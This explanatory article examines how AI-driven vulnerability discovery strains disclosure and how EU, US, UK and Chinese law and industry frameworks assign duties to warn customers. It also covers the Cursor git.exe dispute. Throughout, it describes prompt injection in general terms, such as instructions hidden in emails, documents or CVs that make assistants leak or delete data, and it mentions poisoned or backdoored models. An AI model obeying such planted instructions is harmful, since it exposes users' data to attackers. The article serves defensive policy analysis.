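AI systems now find software flaws much faster than people did, which strains every part of this process. The CVE Program held an online forum on the subject on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In live polls, participants reported that their workload had risen sharply and was barely sustainable, and that automation had helped only to a limited extent.

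Suppliers have to deal with duplicates, false alarms and long, machine-written reports that obscure the real finding. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that outsiders also add work by reporting flaws that a company found internally months earlier. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA argued that finding flaws now takes few resources, so companies should put more into checking and fixing them. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have the least capacity for this work, although many commercial products depend on their code.

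The increase means a longer list of advisories for customers. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories on GitHub in 2026 up to 23 September, or about 39 a day. Each of the three previous years had between 3,376 and 3,693, or about ten a day.

Several speakers warned against reading such figures as a measure of danger. In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security pointed out that the CVE system exists to name flaws, so a higher count can mean that more organisations are looking for flaws and recording them. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers use. Both concluded that customers should set priorities by evidence of exploitation and by what they run.

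A count of advisories is a poor measure of risk, but reviewing a large number of them still takes time. Someone who spent ten minutes deciding whether each GitHub advisory applied would have needed about six and a half hours a day in 2026, up from about an hour and a half. Software can do most of that sorting if the names and versions match, but for AI components they often don't. The case for discounting the count also depends on attackers continuing to use only a small share of known flaws. That share may grow, because a model that can find a flaw can often help write an attack for it.

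Chris Nims of the bank Capital One instead suggested fixing flaws without debating their importance. AI writes many of the bank's fixes, and about 80% of those he discussed needed no changes, though people still review them. This approach suits a company that writes its own software and releases it often. But an operator that buys a model can't repair the weights, so it still has to decide which advisories to act on first.

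### The pilot for frontier AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models also use them to find flaws in other people's products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let these companies assign CVE identifiers to those flaws during a six-month trial. After a formal review, the programme could continue, change or end the arrangement.

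A participating company must have a person check each finding and must provide evidence that others can reproduce. It should give the affected versions in the form most useful to customers, such as a range, and include a fix or mitigation where feasible. It may not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is a numbering organisation. An AI company therefore couldn't use the pilot to number a flaw in a rival's model if the rival had that status and objected.

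If the supplier has no such status, the company must contact it and explain that it may choose another organisation to assign the number. If nobody has assigned one after 72 hours, the company can do so and publish the record. A small supplier is unlikely to produce a fix in three days, so publishing as soon as the rules allow could leave its customers exposed. The pilot also requires participants to notify suppliers before disclosure and to minimise the time when a flaw is public but has no fix. How long customers are exposed will depend largely on whether participants treat 72 hours as the minimum wait or the normal one.

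The most useful part of the programme for customers is the requirement that participants consider how people really use a product. They must assess what conditions an attack needs, how likely those conditions are and which compensating controls exist. If the flaw is reachable only in an installation that the supplier doesn't support, or one with no real security importance, they should not assign an identifier. The programme also recommends that they use their models to suggest configuration changes for customers who can't update immediately. An administrator with a long list of advisories could then act on each one the day it arrives.

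## What the law requires suppliers to tell customers

Suppliers of most software have long been free to decide whether to publish an advisory and what to put in it. The European Union is ending this freedom for products that customers install, but suppliers of hosted services keep much of it.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning the company that develops such a product or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A manufacturer that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. ETSI's standard for AI security, by contrast, is voluntary.

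### What manufacturers owe users

| Duty | What users receive | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an exploited flaw or severe incident | What happened and, where necessary, how users can limit the harm | 11 September 2026 |
| Advisory message with each security update | The relevant information, including any action to take | 11 December 2027 |
| Public information on fixed vulnerabilities | A description, the affected product, the impact, the severity and how to remedy the flaw | 11 December 2027 |
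| Instructions | How to install, use, update and finally retire the product securely, and which circumstances could create significant risks | 11 December 2027 |
| Support period | The month and year in which it ends, stated at the time of purchase | 11 December 2027 |

The law requires less information in an advisory than an operator of an AI system needs. A manufacturer doesn't have to list the preconditions of an attack or give its success rate. In justified cases, it may delay publication until users have had the chance to install the fix.

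The duty to publish begins only once a security update is available, so it doesn't cover a weakness that nobody can fix. In the specimen advisory for Larkfield Summariser, the law would require a notice like Part A, about the summary page that leaked document text. Part B, about the model's tendency to follow instructions inside documents, belongs in the product's instructions. Those product instructions must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, in normal use or foreseeable misuse.

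The instructions come with the product when the customer buys it. If a new attack later raises the attack success rate from 1.5% to 7%, the manufacturer has to update its technical documentation, which includes the instructions. But the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't clearly require the manufacturer to send the new text to existing customers unless someone has exploited the weakness.

Another requirement is harder for AI products to meet. Where applicable, and on the basis of a risk assessment, a product must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". An assistant that obeys instructions in strangers' emails seems to have one. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, the European Commission reads the requirements on risk to mean that manufacturers needn't eliminate all risk, but must reduce what remains to an appropriate level, regardless of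 the cost or their own tolerance for risk. If they can't, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. A supplier might therefore have to sell the assistant without the ability to send email, and a warning in the manual wouldn't be enough.

The law also requires suppliers to provide security updates separately from new functions "where technically feasible". They can easily do this for a filter or a summary page. It may not be feasible for a model's weights, because retraining can also change other behaviour.

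### The support period

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for as long as they expect customers to use the product, and for at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. They must keep each security update available for at least ten years after its release or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer.

Five years is a long time to support a language model, which its developer may replace within months. But the duty applies to the product, so a supplier can put a newer model into a document assistant and keep supporting the assistant. It can also stop fixing old versions if it offers their users the latest one free and they don't have to pay to adapt their hardware or software. The law doesn't mention the cost of retesting a new model, which may be an operator's largest.

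A new model can create further duties for the supplier if it counts as a "substantial modification", which is a change that alters a product's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the security requirements. The law treats the modified version as a new product that needs a fresh assessment. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that even a security update can qualify if it creates risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, for instance by materially altering data flows or adding an interface that outsiders can reach. A filter that blocks one more attack probably wouldn't qualify, but a replacement model that can also browse the web might. After a substantial modification, the manufacturer must reassess the support period, but the period doesn't automatically restart.

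A company that retrains someone else's model and sells the result can become a manufacturer as well. If it builds the model into a new product under its own name, it is responsible for the whole product. An operator that retrains a model only for its own staff doesn't take on these duties, because it isn't putting anything on the market.

### The clock for one exploited flaw

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability to the authorities when they learn that a malicious actor is exploiting it. The deadlines depend on when the manufacturer becomes aware. The Commission's test for awareness is that an initial assessment has established the exploitation with a reasonable degree of certainty, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on the independent website cyberresilienceact.eu.

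In the example of Larkfield's leak, suppose a customer sends in two suspicious summaries, and Larkfield's engineers confirm at 10:00 on Tuesday 24 November that an attacker used them to steal text.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What Larkfield owes the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | A researcher reports the flaw | Nothing, because there is no sign of an attack |
| 17 November | Larkfield releases version 5.3.2 and its advisory | Nothing yet |
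| 24 November, 10:00 | Larkfield confirms the attack | The clock starts |
| 25 November, 10:00 | 24 hours have passed | An early warning, with the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| 27 November, 10:00 | 72 hours have passed | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, the measures taken and the measures users can take |
| 1 December | 14 days have passed since version 5.3.2 | A final report on the severity and impact, the fix and anything known about the attacker |

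The deadline for the final report is debatable. The report is due 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure is available". On 1 December, Larkfield discovered that version 5.3.2 had missed some images and released version 5.3.3. Counting from that release would move the deadline to 15 December. Counting from 17 November is safer, because customers could already limit the harm that day by turning off external images. A report filed on the earlier deadline can state that the first fix was incomplete.

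Larkfield should record when and how it confirmed the attack. The reporting platform opened without a field for the moment of awareness, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so a manufacturer has to prove its timing from its own records.

Attacks on models can be hard to confirm. If an assistant sends a contract to the wrong person, an attacker may have planted an instruction, or the model may have made a mistake. Only an attack counts as exploitation. Telling the two apart requires logs, and if the product is installed, the customer may be the only one who has them.

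Manufacturers submit one report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the platform sends the report to ENISA and to the manufacturer's national CSIRT, a team that handles computer security incidents. The CSIRT passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but can delay doing so in exceptional circumstances.

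A company with no main establishment in the EU reports in the country of its authorised representative. If it has no representative, it reports in the country of its importer, or of its distributor if it has no importer either. If it has none of these, it reports in the EU country where it has the most users. An American company that sells a coding agent directly from its website may well be in this last group.

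After the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, it must inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, but the law doesn't set a 24-hour deadline or any other number of hours for this. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users "in a timely manner", the national team may do so itself. The manufacturer must give notice even if there is no fix, so this is the only duty in the Cyber Resilience Act that clearly requires a warning to existing customers about an unresolved threat. Larkfield revised its advisory the same day, 24 November, which met the duty provided that it also sent the revision to the customers concerned.

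The same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply to severe incidents, and a final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification. An incident can count as severe before it causes any damage. For example, if an attacker replaces a model file on the supplier's download server with one containing malicious code, the supplier must report the incident even if no customer has opened the file, because it could put that code on users' systems.

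When a flaw is in a component, such as the serving library vLLM, a manufacturer must report it only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. From December 2027, the manufacturer must also fix the flaw in its product and tell the component's maintainer about it if the maintainer doesn't already know.

### When a hosted model falls outside the Act

The Commission published its guidance on 27 July 2026. It doesn't bind courts, but the authorities that enforce the law will probably follow it. Under the guidance, software is a product only if the user obtains it and runs it on their own systems, which excludes software that runs on the supplier's servers and that the user reaches over a network. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an app installed on a phone, which is a product, and a web application opened only in a browser, which normally isn't.

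A hosted model that customers use through a website or a programming interface is therefore outside the law in the ordinary case. It can come back in as a "remote data processing solution" when it supports an installed product. This requires three things:

- The processing takes place at a distance from the product.
- Without it, the product couldn't perform one of its functions.
- The product's manufacturer designed and developed the software, or somebody did so under its responsibility.

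A developer's own coding agent usually meets all three conditions. The customer installs the agent, it can't write code without the hosted model, and the same company made both. A flaw in the model then counts as a flaw in the product, even though the customer never receives the weights.

If the agent's maker rents the model from another company, the third condition usually won't be met, because that company designed the model independently. The agent is still a product, and its maker must assess the risks of relying on the model, but this law doesn't require the model's developer to give the agent's users an advisory. Two people can therefore use the same model on the same servers, yet only one of them has a right to be told about its flaws. Although this distinction makes sense for a law about products, it matters little to customers whose documents have leaked.

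Operators of purely hosted services can rely on other rules. NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of networks and information systems, covers cloud services from medium-sized and large companies. Where applicable, these companies must tell customers how to respond to a significant cyber threat that may affect them, and warn them of serious incidents likely to disrupt the service. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a supplier that processes personal data for an operator must tell the operator about a data breach without undue delay. Neither law requires suppliers to tell customers about a flaw that was fixed before anyone exploited it.

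### Weights and open-source models

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code. A file of weights contains numbers, so a supplier could argue that the file alone isn't software. The argument is weaker if the download includes code to load and run the model, as many do. A supplier that sells weights would be safer assuming that the law applies.

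Orrick explains that a company becomes the manufacturer of open-source software when it charges for the software itself, but usually not when it gives the software away and sells support separately. The small organisation in ETSI's guide that releases a legal model openly and earns its income from support agreements would probably avoid most of a manufacturer's duties. It may still count as an open-source software steward, an organisation that gives lasting support to software meant for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties, which include reporting exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities to the extent that they are involved in development.

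To qualify for this treatment, software must have public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Some companies publish weights free of charge but restrict who may use them or for what purpose, so they may have less protection than the word "open" in their marketing implies.

### Old products and the end of support

Products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 generally fall under the main duties only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Under the Commission's guidance, software reaches the market when its maker first supplies that version, and later downloads of the same version don't change the date. A customer who buys a version in 2028 that was first sold in 2026 may therefore have no right under this law to advisory messages or five years of support. Customers should ask when the version was first supplied as well as when support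 ends.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the reporting duty applies however old the product is and continues after support ends, whereas the duty to fix vulnerabilities stops. Suppose support for an installed assistant ended in March and attackers begin to exploit a vulnerability in it in June. The manufacturer must report this to the authorities and, under the same article, warn the affected users, but it doesn't have to fix the vulnerability. Its most useful advice to users may be to disconnect the product.

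Manufacturers don't have to search their past records for attacks. They don't have to report a flaw if they knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it, but they must report it if they knew only about the flaw before then and learned of the exploitation on or after that date.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its use, so it reaches some hosted systems that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't. Its strictest ordinary rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide whether somebody gets a loan. The company that supplies the system, which the law calls the provider, must give its customers instructions for use. On security, these have to cover:

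- the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested and that customers can expect;
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect this level;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the maintenance the system needs, including software updates;
- where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs.

An attack success rate, given with the test conditions, would be a good way to state the expected level of cybersecurity. However, the law asks for metrics only for accuracy, so a provider might try to meet the requirement with a general description. The system itself must resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses. The threats named in the law include poisoned training data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to make the model err and attacks on confidentiality.

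This information must also remain accurate after the sale. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer meets the requirements must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, the customers who use it. If a new attack makes a recruitment tool follow instructions hidden in applicants' CVs, the old security rating may be inaccurate enough to trigger this duty. The AI Act doesn't set an attack success rate that triggers it.

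These rules don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU has amended the law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the amending regulation, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", became applicable on 27 July. The EU's legislators agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

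A developer of a general chatbot or programming interface may fall under the high-risk rules unintentionally. According to draft Commission guidance summarised in Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, developers who want to avoid this should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts. A hardening guide with a chapter on screening job applicants would undermine an exclusion in the contract.

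Separate duties apply to companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which others build into their own systems. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market at that date. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

A provider must give downstream firms enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The minimum list includes the acceptable uses, the architecture, the input and output formats, and the technical means of integrating the model. It doesn't include known vulnerabilities or attack success rates. A downstream firm has a good argument that a tendency to obey hidden instructions is a limitation it has to understand, but the argument would be stronger if the list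 mentioned security tests.

Regulators are entitled to more information than customers are. Providers of the most capable models, which the law considers to pose "systemic risk", must describe their adversarial testing in documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. They must also report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for these models promise to submit a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. None of this requires them to send the same findings to customers.

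Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the downstream documentation if the weights are public, unless the model poses systemic risk. Signatories to the code promise to answer downstream firms' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. An operator could request the results of prompt injection tests this way.

### Liability for a missing security update

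The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after harm occurs. It applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The older rules left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether installed by the customer or used as a hosted service, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

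The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the product is defective because it lacks security updates needed to keep it safe, provided those updates were within the manufacturer's control.

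Suppose a family's home assistant can delete files. In January the supplier learns that a hidden instruction in an email can trigger a deletion. The supplier could add a confirmation step within a week but does nothing, and in June an attacker wipes the family's photographs. The supplier can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody knew of the attack when the family bought the product. If it had released the update in January and the family had refused to install it, the supplier would have a much better defence, because installation was outside its control.

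The directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that fails to provide them can be liable for damages. If a claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court must presume that it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could count as breaking such rules.

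A clear warning about prompt injection will help protect a supplier, since a court has to consider the instructions and the expected use, but it can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A supplier also can't rely on the defence for defects that science couldn't discover at the time, because prompt injection has been public knowledge for years. That defence doesn't cover a discoverable defect, even if nobody could have repaired it.

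Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company whose files leak has to rely on its contract with the supplier. The claim must be for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work. A leak of company files through a flaw like EchoLeak would therefore usually fall outside the directive, since copying files doesn't destroy or corrupt them, although the GDPR may give the people concerned a separate claim.

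### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

None of these countries has an exact counterpart to the EU's rules, and China comes closest.

| Country | Duties in law | Duties through government contracts | Voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general duty to send customers advisories; makers of connected medical devices must plan for vulnerabilities and provide updates | Federal agencies can require evidence of secure development, and devices they buy must meet federal security standards | CISA's Secure by Design pledge and NIST's AI risk framework |
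| United Kingdom | Makers of connected consumer devices must publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period of security updates | Departments can write security requirements into their contracts | Codes of practice for AI security and for software security |
| China | Suppliers must tell the government about flaws within two days, and promptly tell affected users who need to act | State buyers can add requirements | National standards that no law makes compulsory |

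The US government has relied more on its buying power than on a general law. Under the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, agencies generally can't buy connected devices that fail to meet NIST's standards, which include handling vulnerability reports. In January 2026, the White House budget office ended a uniform requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development, and each agency now decides what evidence it wants. Private customers may benefit from what suppliers do for the government, but they can't demand it.

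The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about security. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish information about their risk management and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law mainly addresses catastrophic harm and doesn't give an ordinary operator the right to an advisory about, for example, an email assistant that leaks data.

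The United Kingdom's product security rules, in force since April 2024, cover devices such as smart speakers and doorbells. A voice assistant supplied with a speaker may therefore benefit from them, but a language model supplied on its own does not. The government's software security code would partly fill this gap. Under the code, suppliers should give customers at least a year's notice before support ends and tell them about incidents that could seriously affect them. The code is voluntary unless a customer's contract requires it.

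China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect in September 2021. A supplier must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. In the EU, the reporting period starts only once a flaw has been exploited. If users need to install an update or take another measure, the Chinese rules also require the supplier to tell them promptly about the risk and the remedy, and to offer technical support.

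The Chinese rules also generally bar researchers from publishing details of a flaw before the supplier has a fix, and from sending undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the supplier. This makes it harder to warn developers in different countries about an attack that works on all their models. Early reporting also gives the state a collection of flaws that most customers can't yet fix, which is itself a security risk. The EU collects fewer unfixed flaws because it doesn't require a report until there is evidence of an attack.

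### One model and four customers

Suppose a medium-sized French company trains a general-purpose model without systemic risk and offers it in several forms in 2028. A travel agency uses the hosted model through a programming interface to answer customers' questions. A software company pays for the weights and builds them into its own product. A law firm buys and installs the developer's document assistant, first released that year. A university downloads a smaller version that the developer gives away under an open-source licence.

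A researcher then finds that text in an uploaded document can make every version reveal passages from other documents. The developer retrains the models, and the attack success rate falls from 10% to 1%.

| Customer | If nobody has exploited the flaw | If attackers have exploited it | What the customer learns about the remaining 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm, installed assistant | A free update with an advisory message | A notice with measures to limit the harm | A warning in the instructions, if the risk is significant |
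| Software company, paid weights | The same, if the weights count as software | The same, on the same condition | The same, plus the AI Act's information on limitations |
| Travel agency, hosted model | No specific notice | A notice if personal data has leaked, or if the threat or disruption is serious enough for NIS2 | The AI Act's information on limitations |
| University, free open-source weights | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, though the authorities may receive a report | Usually nothing |

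The developer must publish information about "fixed" vulnerabilities, but it could argue that a vulnerability isn't fixed if an attack still works 1% of the time. The advisory message must accompany any security update that addresses an identified issue, even if the update doesn't fully fix it. The law firm should therefore hear about the flaw, but the public, including companies deciding whether to buy the product, might not.

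The software company has duties to its own customers. It must take care when choosing components, fix vulnerabilities in its product and report any it finds in the model to the developer. If the weights count as a product, the developer must give the software company the information it needs to meet the security requirements. If they don't, the software company may have to explain a flaw to its customers even though nobody was required to give it the information to do so.

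The law leaves the largest gap for the travel agency. If the developer finds no breach or serious threat, it can fix the hosted model without notice, and the agency then has no reason to search its own logs for a leak that the developer couldn't see. The agency can ask for a contract that requires notice, including the dates of the exposure and the success rate after the fix. A large customer may get those terms, but a small agency will probably have to accept the developer's standard ones.

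## What the developer must secure itself and what it may leave to the customer

If the developer tells the travel agency that attacks on the hosted model still succeed 1% of the time, the agency knows about the risk, but the risk is just as large. The law only partly settles whether the developer has done its duty by giving notice or must keep reducing the risk, since a business whose files leak mostly has to rely on its contract.

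### The case for developer responsibility

In its 2023 guidelines for secure AI development, the Australian Cyber Security Centre prioritises "taking ownership of security outcomes for customers". By this standard, a developer whose customers keep losing data still has a problem to solve, even if it warned them in the manual.

Under the guidelines, developers should first build in protections and secure defaults, then use a notice only for the risks that remain. Ideally, the Centre would have developers make the secure setting the only one. It also wants them to explain riskier capabilities, require users to opt in to them, and provide good audit logs at no extra charge. An email assistant built this way would arrive unable to send messages, and an administrator would have to read what could go wrong before turning that function on.

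Only the developer of a hosted model can retrain its weights. The developer may also see attacks on all its customers, so it can notice when the same strange sentence appears in forty companies' documents in one week. Each company sees the sentence once and may not find it suspicious.

The developer also sets the defaults, which matter because many customers never change them. Suppose an optional setting blocks 90% of attacks, but only one customer in five turns it on. If attackers target all customers equally, the setting blocks 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of attacks overall. A weaker protection that is on for everyone and blocks half of attacks would stop more than twice as many.

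This case is harder to make against a developer that releases weights and can't tell who runs them. The Centre acknowledges that AI products now often combine parts from several companies, which makes it hard for end users to tell who is responsible for security, but it still assigns that responsibility to the component providers. That is a lot to ask of a small developer whose model is used in a hospital product without its knowledge.

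### The case for customer responsibility

The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether an operator will use it to summarise lunch menus or medical records. Only the operator knows what data the model can reach, which permissions it has and how much harm a mistake would do. A 1% attack success rate may be acceptable for menus but far too high for medical records, so the developer can't set one limit that suits both.

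Some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, can be contained only in the application. For example, an operator can deny a model that reads strangers' documents access to the payment system. NVIDIA's view that most AI vulnerabilities are in the surrounding software leads to the same conclusion.

Sharing responsibility also gives operators a reason to be careful. If the developer had to pay for every loss, an operator could connect the assistant to everything and leave the developer with the risk. Operators often answer to their own customers anyway. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the bereavement policy.

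But operators often lack the information and bargaining power to carry this responsibility. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, notes that end-users may have little leverage or visibility further up the supply chain, while suppliers reasonably reply that they are only one link in it.

The developer should do whatever it can do once for all customers, and the operator should make the decisions that depend on its own data and permissions. Many disputes are about risks that both could reduce, such as prompt injection. For these risks, the developer has to show that it did its share before leaving the rest to the operator.

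### ETSI's division of duties

ETSI's standard for AI security, EN 304 223, assigns some duties to developers, some to operators and many to both. The table lists the duties that affect what a customer learns or has to do, and separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should").

| Subject | Developers shall | Developers should | Operators shall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Design systems to withstand attacks | – | Do the same, and apply controls to the risks they identify |
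| Unneeded functions and permissions | Manage the risk of functions the system doesn't need, and limit its permissions | – | Limit the system's permissions |
| Threats nobody can resolve | Tell operators | Describe the risk, its impact and what to do | Tell end-users |
| Security tests | Test everything they release | Share the findings with operators | Test the system before deployment, with developers' support |
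| Documentation | Record the design and the maintenance plans | Give operators the record, including limitations and failure modes | Justify any use of a poorly documented model |
| Configuration | Give operators all the information they need to guide end-users | – | Give end-users guidance on configuration and limitations |
| Updates | Provide them where possible and notify operators | Help operators evaluate model changes | Deliver them to end-users |
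| Reports from researchers | Publish a disclosure policy | – | Publish one too |

The weak wording on security tests hurts operators the most, because a developer could find that an attack succeeds 7% of the time, keep the figure to itself and still meet every requirement about testing. The operator would then have to repeat the measurement. ETSI expects developers to support the operator's tests but doesn't define that support.

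The documentation requirements have a similar gap. An operator that uses a poorly documented model must be able to justify its choice, carry out a risk assessment, put mitigating controls in place and share its justification with end-users. The developer is only encouraged to hand over its records, even though doing so could have prevented this work.

The configuration requirement partly makes up for these gaps. If the developer is a separate company, it must provide "all necessary information" for the operator's guidance to end-users. An operator could argue that it can't advise staff on email settings without knowing how often injections succeed. The developer might reply that a general warning is enough, and it isn't clear from the wording who is right.

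ETSI also doesn't define when a threat "cannot be resolved". The developer decides this itself, even though it saves money by deciding that a threat can't be resolved. Operators may consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. This is sensible for a company that bears its own losses, but a company whose customers would suffer most of the harm may accept too much risk.

### Shared-responsibility schemes

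Cloud companies have long published charts showing which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's. Several companies and industry groups have now drawn up similar schemes for AI.

Microsoft divides an AI service into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including the model, the plugins and the safety systems. When customers build their own applications on Azure, Microsoft shares responsibility with them for the model's design, tuning and integration.

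Microsoft recommends starting with finished products because they leave the customer with the least to secure. That is good advice for a company without AI specialists, though Microsoft sells the products it recommends. But as CoSAI notes, customers of fully managed applications can see little of how the model behaves and depend on the provider's safety systems.

CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group within the standards consortium OASIS Open. Its governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. The central principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, so that companies can't blame one another after an incident. CoSAI applies this to the different kinds of text that reach a model:

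| Text | Finished application | Managed platform | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Application developer | Customer | Customer |
| Retrieved documents | Application developer | Shared | Customer |
| Instructions for calling tools | Application developer | Provider of the agent platform | Customer |
| Built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

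The customer's share grows from left to right. The only "shared" entry is for retrieved documents on a managed platform. Indirect prompt injections often arrive through these documents, so no single party is accountable for one of the most common routes of attack, even though the scheme is meant to identify one.

Agents also complicate the principle, because it becomes less certain who is accountable for them as they act with less supervision. When a person approves or supervises an agent's actions, CoSAI holds the application developer accountable for its behaviour. When the agent works largely alone, the application developer shares accountability with the provider of the agent platform. For fully autonomous agents, CoSAI advises customers to put the platform provider's accountability in the contract.

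CoSAI's own example is a chatbot that leaks personal data from a database after a prompt injection. It gives each party something to answer for:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider is accountable for keeping the damage contained, for instance by isolating customers from each other.
- The application developer is accountable for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
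- The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could read.

This is a better way to investigate an incident than looking for a single culprit, but it is less clear what a provider accountable for susceptibility must do when no provider can remove it. If a paragraph in the model card is enough, the original question remains of whether notice alone satisfies the duty. CoSAI does list adversarial test results among the minimum evidence customers should get from a model provider, which is firmer than ETSI's recommendation to share test findings.

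The largest gap concerns models that customers run themselves. CoSAI says the model provider's responsibility for these varies "by model source". Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* says the cloud provider is generally not responsible for security flaws in a model that the customer chooses to run on the provider's servers. Suppose a clinic rents a server and installs a free model that a stranger has retrained, and a researcher later finds a backdoor in the model. The cloud provider has no duty to warn the clinic, the stranger may have disappeared, and the original developer may not know that the copy exists.

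A more detailed scheme, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), accompanies 247 control objectives spread over five roles in the supply chain. But assigning a task doesn't ensure that anyone does it, and CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to law, contracts and company policy. CoSAI also notes that Amazon's cloud business had no published AI scheme when the framework came out.

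Security Boulevard's opinion piece *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) proposes that model companies be responsible for responding to vulnerabilities and be required to supply something like a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. An auditor could readily check whether a developer answered vulnerability reports on time and notified its customers, but would find it much harder to certify how well a model resists attacks nobody has invented yet.

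### The dispute over Cursor

In July 2026, the makers of the code editor Cursor cited shared responsibility to defend their decision not to treat a flaw as theirs. Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, and most track changes with a program called Git. When Cursor opened a repository on Windows, it looked for Git in several places, including the repository itself. If an attacker had put a malicious file named git.exe in the top folder, Cursor ran it without asking the user or involving the AI model.

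*Cursor 0day* gives the security company Mindgard's account of reporting the flaw. Mindgard reported it on 15 December 2025 and at first got no reply. Cursor's security chief later said that an automated process had failed, and invited Mindgard to submit the report through Cursor's private bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws. The programme closed the report as "informative" and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne, which runs the programme's platform, reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard's further requests for updates went unanswered.

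On 14 July, after more than six months and nearly 200 new versions of Cursor, Mindgard published the details. As interim measures, it suggested that companies block programs of that name from running in project folders and that individuals open unfamiliar repositories only in an isolated environment.

Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) argues that customers decide which repositories, prompts and tools to bring into their environment, so problems that depend on malicious material already being there generally fall outside its bounty programme. Cursor pointed out that the flaw affected only Windows and required a file with a specific name. It also said that customers who work with suspicious repositories could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. Cursor accepted blame for not replying to Mindgard promptly.

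Mindgard disputed most of this in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* Programmers open unfamiliar repositories every day to inspect them, and Cursor gave no sign that opening a folder would run a program. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people use Cursor for. Mindgard added that Cursor hadn't shown that restricted mode would stop this attack. It also argued that a bounty programme's rules determine who gets paid, not whether customers need a fix.

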